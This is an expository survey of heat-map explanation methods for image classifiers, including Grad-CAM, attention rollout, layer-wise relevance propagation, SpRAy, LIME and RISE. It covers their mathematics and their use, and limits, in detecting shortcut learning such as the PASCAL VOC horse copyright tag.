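A class activation map has one value for each position in the last feature maps. In VGG-16, those feature maps are 14 by 14 for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each value covers a square 16 pixels wide. In ResNet they are 7 by 7, and each square is 32 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in published maps come from interpolating between these values, which adds no detail. If a nurse's head is 40 pixels across, the map can't separate the face from the hair or the collar. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin.

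Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the picture by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation. The result shows details such as stripes and whiskers. But guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", as the Grad-CAM paper points out, so only the coarse Grad-CAM map separates the two labels.

A more direct remedy is to use earlier layers, which have smaller cells. But these layers respond more to edges and textures than to objects, and Grad-CAM's maps get worse the earlier the layer. Recent methods combine several layers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer's gradients into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then keeps only the strongest patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. A channel can therefore count for more in one place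 than in another, as in HiResCAM, but with less noise. Finally, the method merges the maps from layers with different cell sizes.

On brain scans with small tumours, their method hit the target in the pointing game 71% more often than HiResCAM, the best of the eight methods they compared it with. Merging layers raised the hit rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. They calculate that merging stops being worthwhile once the object covers more than about four cells. The extra computing time was 3%. Score-CAM, which avoids gradients by running the network once for every channel, took about eight times as long as the gradient methods.

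Most of these gains are in locating the object, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as being faithful. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) argues that several popular variants, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, confuse locating objects with explaining decisions. One of Cai's checks is to request a map for the label the network scores lowest, which for a photograph of a cat and a dog was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. If a method still highlights the animals, it is locating objects regardless of the label.

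### Transformers

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that the CAM formula carries over directly to vision transformers that average their patch tokens before the last layer, with patches in place of positions. The map still adds up to the class score, but it is a less certain guide to where the evidence lies, because by the last layer self-attention has mixed information from the whole photograph into every token. A patch of wall may be bright because of the stethoscope next to it.

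The original vision transformer reads its answer from the classification token instead. One simple heat map for this design, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists among the common ones, shows how much attention the classification token gives each patch in the last layer. It has the same mixing problem. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the attention back to the original patches. In each layer, a token keeps its old content and adds a mixture of the others, so they give half the weight to each:

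A = 0.5 · attention + 0.5 · identity

Here attention is the table of weights between tokens, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units (heads). The identity table links each token only to itself. Multiplying the tables of all the layers together gives each patch's share in the final classification token.

For example, take a network with two layers. In the first, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, and the classification token attends only to itself. In the second, the classification token attends only to patch 1. Last-layer attention gives all the credit to patch 1. Rollout gives 0.25 to each patch and leaves 0.5 on the classification token.

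Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a second text model, which judged whether a review was positive, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it ignores what the tokens contain and counts only how much attention they receive.

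A bigger drawback for our purpose is that rollout estimates what reaches the classification token regardless of which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) explains. The maps for "doctor" and "nurse" are therefore identical. Rollout could show that a network attends to faces, but not which label the faces favour. As an alternative, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) offered relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers.

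Many researchers apply Grad-CAM to transformers instead. They drop the classification token, arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each number in a token as a channel. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that did this or something similar and found that most did not fully explain how. Researchers can take the "feature maps" from at least six places in each transformer block, and each place gives the heat map a different meaning. A common choice is the tokens just before they enter the attention step.

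The choice of where to take the tokens can determine whether there is a map at all. In the last block, the patch tokens affect the label only through the attention step. After that step, the network uses only the classification token, so the gradient for every patch token taken there is exactly zero. Taking the tokens before the attention step avoids a blank map, but the result may still be poor. Chapagai and colleagues did this with a transformer trained on chest radiographs and got attributions spread almost evenly over the image.

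Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, designed BiCAM, a map for transformers that keeps the negative values. For each patch, it multiplies the patch's content, the gradient of the class score, and the attention that the classification token gives the patch, then adds up the results over the last two-thirds of the layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is red on the elephant and blue on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. Clipping removed this kind of information in the doctor example. Su and Luo caution that blue means only that slightly strengthening those features would lower the score, not that removing the zebra would raise it.

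BiCAM's maps overlapped with marked objects far better than rollout's did, scoring 0.37 against 0.07 on one set of photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this gap comes from a setting that makes the attention weights more even than they are in the network. With the network's own weights, BiCAM's overlap fell to about 0.11. BiCAM did about equally well with and without the setting in tests that delete patches, so the setting seems to make the map look much better without making it much more faithful.

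### One map for every word

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an early system that chose its answer from a fixed list. When they asked what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for "red" covered its red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap. Current models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has its own score, so each can have its own heat map.

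Every token also depends on the text before it, which creates a new difficulty. After "a doctor with a", a model might produce "stethoscope" with hardly any influence from the image. A heat map for that word may also pick up regions that mattered for "doctor". Token Activation Maps correct for this by estimating how much of a word's map comes from the earlier text, subtracting that part and filtering out the remaining noise. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) uses the method to study descriptions of paintings.

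In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) split up the score of the word itself. Each attention layer adds something from every earlier token to the model's internal state, and the word's score is a weighted sum of that state. They can therefore use numbers the model has already computed to calculate how much each image patch adds directly to the score. The method leaves out indirect routes, in which a patch first changes another token, and drops negative contributions. Gong and colleagues accept that other maps may be more faithful, but theirs did better than Grad-CAM and rollout in deletion tests on a small version of the model Qwen2.5-VL.

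They also made maps for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Multiplying the attention from image to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to answer shows which regions' information reached the answer through the written reasoning. If little information did, the model may not have used that reasoning to produce its answer.

Their main aim was to use the maps in training. They took about 8,000 questions with a hand-drawn box around the relevant part of each image, and rewarded the model for correct answers and for maps that fell inside the box. They report better answers and better-placed maps. But a map that the model has been trained to produce is no longer good evidence about that model. Training could make the map plausible by changing the direct contributions, which the map measures, without changing the indirect ones, which it leaves out.

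*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) extends word-by-word maps to nine models that also process sound. For each word describing an event, such as a dog barking, the method gives positive and negative scores to regions of the video frames, moments in the soundtrack, words in the question and words already written. Each kind of input has its own colour scale, so a deep red in the soundtrack may stand for a smaller contribution than a pale red in the video. Readers have to compare the totals printed below the pictures to find out whether the model relied more on the soundtrack or the video.

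## Horses with a source tag: relevance propagation and the search for shortcuts

The shortcut in the doctor and nurse classifier was fairly easy to guess. A stranger one went unnoticed for almost a decade in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories that researchers used to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of the set's horse photographs came from one horse-themed website and had a small copyright tag near the bottom edge, so a classifier could label them correctly by detecting the tag.

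Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found the tag while comparing two classifiers. The older, a Fisher vector classifier, summarises the small-scale texture of the image and of several parts of it in a long list of numbers, then computes a weighted sum for each category. The other was a deep convolutional network, trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The two classifiers were almost equally good at ranking photographs with horses above those without, with average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom-left corner, where the researchers saw the tag when they looked closely.

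In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) checked this by editing the photographs. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended cues from its handler, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts.

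The edits are better evidence than the heat maps because they show the tag's effect whether or not the maps are faithful. They cover only a few published examples, but results on the rest of the test set are consistent with them. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. Test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the tag also appeared in test photographs.

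Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one classifier learned the shortcut. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate numbers for each quarter of the image, so it can give a corner its own weights. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which is much larger and includes zebras and sorrel horses.

### Sharing a score backwards

The researchers made these heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) had introduced the method a few months before the tag was discovered. LRP treats the class score as an amount of relevance to distribute. It divides the output unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

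If input i has the value aᵢ and its connection to unit j has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ. Unit j, with relevance Rⱼ, passes back to input i the amount

R(i←j) = [zᵢⱼ / zⱼ] · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + …

Suppose the "horse" score is 4, with 3 contributed by a tag detector and 1 by a detector of horse outlines. Relevance propagation gives the detectors relevances of 3 and 1, then divides each detector's relevance among its inputs. An input that feeds several units receives the sum of its shares from them. Each layer preserves the total relevance, so the pixels' relevances add up to the class score. Integrated gradients instead add up to the change in the score from a baseline image.

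LRP doesn't require a baseline, but zero acts much like one. An input of zero contributes nothing, so it receives no relevance. This is the same problem as explaining a black car with a black baseline. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into it with networks that play video games on a black background, and switched to a different rule for the lowest layer.

The basic rule also goes wrong when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one input and −2.9 from another, so its value is 0.1. The next layer multiplies this by 20, which gives the unit a relevance of 2. The rule then assigns 3 / 0.1 × 2 = 60 to the first input and −58 to the second. These still sum to 2, but two such large opposite values would dominate the heat map.

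The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a positive constant ε, with the same sign as the sum:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / [zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)] · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the two inputs receive about 5.45 and −5.27. These are more reasonable, but they add up to 0.18 instead of 2, so 91% of the unit's relevance is lost. Bach and colleagues accepted this kind of loss and set ε to 100 for part of the Fisher vector classifier, because the resulting maps did best in a test that scrambles the most relevant features first and measures how fast the score falls.

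For the deep network, they used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Inputs with positive contributions share twice the unit's relevance, and those with negative contributions share −1 times it. In the example, the two groups receive 4 and −2 in total, which again add up to 2. So the maps of the two classifiers differ partly because the researchers used different rules. The Fisher vector maps also look coarser because the last step spreads relevance evenly over patches of pixels.

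If ε = 0 and the units have no biases, LRP on a ReLU network assigns each input a relevance equal to its value times its gradient. LRP therefore has some of the same faults as the gradient. In the earlier example of a score that levels off as bleeding increases, the bleeding receives no relevance once the curve is flat, because a constant in the network supplies the whole score.

Transformers need extra rules because self-attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, whereas the basic rule assumes fixed weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. AttnLRP (2024) also has rules for the attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that a single backward pass with a slightly modified gradient can compute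 such relevances efficiently. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that a full account must also assign relevance to information about each token's position.

### Clustering the heat maps

Checking heat maps one by one works only if the checker happens to open the right ones. Four-fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so many of their maps may look fine. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point about shortcuts in general. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups before anyone looks at them:

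1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph in a category.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Find groups of maps that have many links among themselves and few to the rest.
5. Have a person inspect each group.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering. We write the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a second table, D. Then we compute

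L = D − W

Multiplying L by a list of numbers, one per map, gives the total difference between each map's number and those of its neighbours. If the numbers are the same within each separate group, the result is zero. An eigenvalue of L is the factor by which L scales a list that it changes in no other way, so L has one eigenvalue of zero for every separate group. For four maps linked in two pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, they become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. The jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such jumps, using a rescaled version of L.

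SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two it relied on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. Clustering the photographs instead of the heat maps didn't separate the tagged ones. The deep network's heat maps formed one connected group.

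The researchers had found the tag years earlier, so this was a test on a known answer. They had also inspected the deep network's maps for all 20 categories by eye and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy then picked out the "aeroplane" category as unusual. In one small group of aeroplane maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image, where there was no aeroplane.

The cause was how they had prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the empty strips around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. This usually produces smooth blue bands above and below an aeroplane in flight, and the network had learned to treat these bands as evidence for "aeroplane".

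To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in five other ways. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane photographs, with random noise in the strips lowering it the most and sky-blue strips the least. Sky-blue strips also raised the average "aeroplane" score of photographs without aeroplanes, which is hard to explain unless the network uses the strips. The lower scores alone would be weak evidence, because noise or cropping might disturb the network for other reasons. These are changes in average scores, so they don't show how many photographs the network would mislabel. Lapuschkin and colleagues also say that the network did not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes.

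The deep network had looked like the sound one in the horse comparison, so the padding artefact shows why a model shouldn't be cleared on the basis of one category. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy on brain scans and attributed another shortcut to image preparation, in this case the routine removal of the skull from the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to ImageNet, photographs of faces and images of skin lesions. It also reduced the models' reliance on the artefacts through further training or by adding layers that block them.

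### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The source tag affected one category in one classifier. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained without category labels, and train only a small classifier on its output. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues reported several such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

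A model trained without labels has no class score for LRP to share out. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is calculated by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the products. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. Suppose each list has only one entry. In the first radiograph its value is 3, with 2 from printed text and 1 from the lungs. In the second it is 4, with 3 from text and 1 from the lungs. The similarity is 12, and BiLRP assigns 2 × 3 = 6 of it to the pair of texts and 1 × 1 = 1 to the pair of lungs. The two pairs that match text with lungs get the remaining 5.

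They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, after building a COVID-19 classifier on top of it. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases. It correctly classified every test image from a large American archive, which contained only negative cases. The other test images came from a mixed public collection, where it raised false alarms on 10 of the 25 negative images (40%). In the BiLRP maps of two pairs of positive cases, the similarity came largely from text printed on the radiographs. That is a plausible cause of the false alarms, but the sample is small and the maps don't prove the connection.

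The evidence is better for CLIP, a general model trained on images and text from the internet. BiLRP showed that CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed from an early layer the feature maps that responded most to text. Accuracy returned to 85.0% with the logos and was 85.2% on the original images.

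Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, barely reacted to the logo, but for all three, BiLRP attributed the similarity of fish photographs to the people in them. On a test set with rebalanced categories and only photographs that included people, accuracy with Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, while that of an ordinary network trained with labels fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough for that, so training doesn't reward them for representing the fish.

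They also found a shortcut in factory inspection. A simple detector flagged a product as defective if its photograph differed too much, pixel by pixel, from photographs of good products. LRP showed that part of the detector's score came from fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input solved most of the problem.

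### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Successes like these, or the well-known discovery that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, don't show how often people miss a shortcut when they look at an explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measured this by deliberately building shortcuts into models.

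The researchers used radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that it assigned to other categories, added the artefact and counted how many switched to the linked category. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and category.

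They then tested four kinds of heat map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. On tagged hand radiographs, they compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a similarity scale where two random images score close to 0. The spurious model's maps scored from 0.65 to 0.81, but the normal model's maps also scored from 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. For dogs, plain gradient maps marked the tag slightly better when the model did not use it (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore not enough to show that a model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

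Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on images without the artefact, to imitate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut. For hand radiographs, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both models (0.75), so it wouldn't alert the user. The other three methods scored from 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity under the study's own guideline, so their maps did differ between the models. That difference would hardly help the user, though, because separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, most users have only one model to look at, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

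They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only the predictions. Others saw TCAV, which measures how much a category depends on a concept that the user specifies, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. Half the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

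| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious model without a warning, and only the TCAV group rejected it with one. The SmoothGrad maps may have raised some doubt, since people who saw them rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a doubtful user might well use the model anyway.

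*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on its ability to reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. But a good score would not show that people notice the shortcut, which most of the groups in Adebayo and colleagues' study failed to do.

Clustering partly solves this problem. SpRAy processes a whole dataset, so the user doesn't have to guess which images contain the shortcut, as long as some of them do. It found the padding artefact, which nobody had suspected, so explanations can sometimes reveal unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor clustering, so their results don't show how well people would detect shortcuts from groups of maps.

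However, clustering can't recover what the maps leave out, so it might miss a blurred background. It also depends on where the relevance falls. The copyright tag was easy to group because it was nearly always in the same place, and a tag that moved around the image would probably be harder to find. Even when a group is clear, a person has to judge whether it represents a shortcut or a valid cue, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out. That person should also test the suspected cue by removing it and by pasting it into other images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, because a heat map can highlight a tag that the model ignores.

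A shortcut that the model uses for nearly every image may not form a separate group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The classifier used water in almost every boat photograph, so SpRAy found only one or two weakly separated groups. Averaging all the boat heat maps showed the problem more directly, because the relevance was concentrated at the bottom of the image, where the water usually is.

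## Huskies and wolves: LIME, a simple model fitted around one image

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, which is probably the best-known shortcut in image classification. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to separate the two animals using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

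The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten photographs with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method the paper introduced, and answered again.

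| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them. Being asked the same question twice may have made some students look harder. The students also never saw a good classifier, so we can't tell whether LIME helped them distinguish good classifiers from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. Snow is also an easy cue to show, because it fills large areas and is separate from the animal.

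### How LIME works

LIME fits its surrogate model to altered copies of one photograph. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the procedure with the standard software's default settings:

1. Split the photograph into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position and produced about 60 regions per photograph in their experiments.
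2. Make 1,000 copies. For each copy, toss a coin for every region. Heads leaves the region alone, and tails replaces all its pixels with the region's mean colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more regions are off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which regions are on.
6. Highlight the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

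For copy i, let zᵢ be the list of ones (region on) and zeros (region off), yᵢ the classifier's output and πᵢ the weight. The surrogate model is g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, with one coefficient for each of the d regions. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

[sum over copies of πᵢ · (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))²] + λ · [sum over regions of βⱼ²]

The last term, with λ = 1, discourages large coefficients but makes little difference with 1,000 copies. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the objective more generally, as a measure of poor fit plus a measure of complexity. For images, they kept the explanation simple by allowing only a fixed number of nonzero coefficients.

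The weight depends on t, the share of regions that are off, and on a bandwidth ν, which is 0.25 by default:

π = exp[−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)]

A copy with a tenth of its regions off gets a weight of 0.98, one with half off gets 0.50, and one with nine-tenths off gets 0.02. In practice, the coin tosses matter more than the weights. With 60 regions, over 95% of the copies lose between 22 and 38 of them, and a copy that loses only a tenth practically never occurs. "Local" therefore covers much larger changes to the image here than it does for a gradient. This helps when a score has levelled off, because losing half the picture will often bring the score back down to where it responds to changes. Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a different scheme that also picks the number of regions to keep at random, so more of the copies are nearly complete.

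### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. The general formula is complicated, but it becomes simple when the bandwidth is so wide that all copies count equally:

βⱼ = 2 · (E[f | region j is on] − E[f])

f is the classifier's output and E is the average over all possible copies. Region j is on in half of them, so the coefficient also equals the average output with the region on minus the average output with it off.

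Suppose a detector outputs 1 if three particular regions are all on, and 0 otherwise. All three are on in 1/8 of the copies. Among copies where one of them is already on, the other two are on in 1/4. Each of the three regions therefore gets

2 · (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4

Any other region gets a weight of 2 · (1/8 − 1/8) = 0, so LIME marks exactly the regions the detector needs. If the detector needs p regions, each of them gets a weight of 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on handwritten digits, and LIME's default settings gave nearly the predicted values.

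The sizes of the coefficients are harder to interpret. Switching off any one of the three regions takes the output from 1 to 0, yet each region's coefficient is only 1/4. The surrogate predicts 1/2 for the intact photograph, where the detector outputs 1. A detector that outputs 1 when at least one of the three regions is on also leads to coefficients of 1/4, because its average output is 1 with a given region on and 3/4 with it off. So the coefficients don't show whether the classifier requires all the highlighted regions or whether any one of them is enough.

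Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, found something like the second case in a photograph of a husky, which a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME gave the two most important regions coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first of these regions visible, the probability was still 77%, and showing both raised it to just 81%.

Sokol and Flach replace the linear model with a decision tree, which checks one region after another and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. A small tree can reproduce both three-region detectors exactly. After fitting the tree, they replace each branch's prediction with the classifier's real output for the least altered copy on that branch. The tree then matches the classifier exactly for those copies, though not necessarily for others on the same branch. One tree can also cover several labels, whereas LIME needs a separate linear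 model for each.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) treats LIME's coefficients as an explanation only if the surrogate predicts the network's outputs well. That requirement seems right for the sizes of the coefficients but too strict for their ranking. For the detector that needs all three regions, the linear model explains only 3/7 of the variation in the output (an R² of 0.43), but it still picks out the correct regions.

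### Two close relatives

For a classifier that is just a weighted sum of pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui obtained an exact result at any bandwidth. If pixel u has weight λᵤ, value xᵤ and replacement value x̄ᵤ, then

βⱼ = sum over the pixels u in region j of λᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ)

To approximate a smooth deep network by such a sum, they used the averaged gradients from the integrated gradients method as weights. The formula then gives the sum of the integrated gradients over the pixels in region j, with the replacement image as the baseline.

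How well this works depends on the network. Garreau and Mardaoui listed the top five regions from each method and divided the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. On 1,000 small photographs, this overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs and three widely used deep networks, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 for a random choice. The link does not hold for models built from decision trees, whose gradients are zero everywhere.

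The formula also shows that LIME's default settings can miss a feature the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises wolves by the average brightness of the bottom of the picture, replacing a region with its own mean colour leaves that average unchanged, so every coefficient is zero. The husky classifier was similar, and Sokol and Flach doubt its published explanation for a related reason, since snow replaced with its mean colour still looks like snow. But that fault would make LIME understate the snow's importance, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe their switched-off regions as grey. Their check on 60 other photographs, which didn't rely on LIME, also supports the role of snow. The objection is more serious for someone who runs the default software on a model with an unknown shortcut.

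Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispensed with the regression. RISE covers the photograph with random masks and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

S(u) = E[f | pixel u is visible]

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this reading is exact only for masks that keep or remove each pixel completely. LIME's wide-bandwidth formula differs from RISE's only in subtracting the overall average, which is the same for every region, and doubling the result. With the same masks, the two methods would therefore rank the regions identically. For the detector that needs three regions, RISE gives each of them 1/4 and everything else 1/8, so a RISE map is not zero even in regions the classifier ignores.

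In practice, RISE and LIME differ in their masks. RISE switches the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid with soft edges and shifts it by a random distance, so it needs no superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In one of their photographs of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" marked the black sheep, and they suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. RISE did somewhat better than LIME in tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance, although LIME used only 1,000 altered copies of each image.

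### The same photograph, a different map

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists stability, fidelity and adaptation to particular fields among LIME's main challenges. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same photograph can highlight different regions. Garreau and Mardaoui's proof provides little reassurance, because the number of copies it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and, at the default bandwidth, includes a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷.

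A run can go wrong in the extreme case where a detector fires only when ten particular regions out of 60 are all on. That happens in about one copy in 1,024, so a typical run of 1,000 copies contains about one success. The regression then gives nearly equal credit to the ten regions that matter and to about 25 others that happened to be on in that copy, and those 25 would be different in another run.

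In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) saw much the same thing in real networks. When they replaced regions with grey, the label's probability was often close to zero no matter which regions they hid, and LIME's maps changed with the random seed.

Using more copies makes the explanations more stable, and drawing the copies differently can also help. *GLIME* (2023) attributes part of the instability to narrow bandwidths, which make the weights so small that the regression has too little information for a stable solution. Its variants gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

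Using fewer regions also makes LIME's rankings more stable. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed across runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 with quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, 0.93 with boxes around pieces of text, and 0.98 with a 4 by 4 grid. But each grid cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so the stable ranking may not be very informative.

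### Regions that hide the cue

The choice of regions also affects what LIME can find. Telnoff and colleagues worked with RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Many of the documents carry identification codes that reveal the category, and earlier research had shown that classifiers use them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so a user who checked only the top regions would have missed the shortcut. A superpixel that mixes a small code with blank paper dilutes the code's effect.

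This comparison favours text boxes because it covers only documents where they revealed the code, leaving out any where only SLIC did. Text boxes alone also can't highlight a table line or an empty margin. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on the default regions, because LIME failed to reveal a shortcut that was already known.

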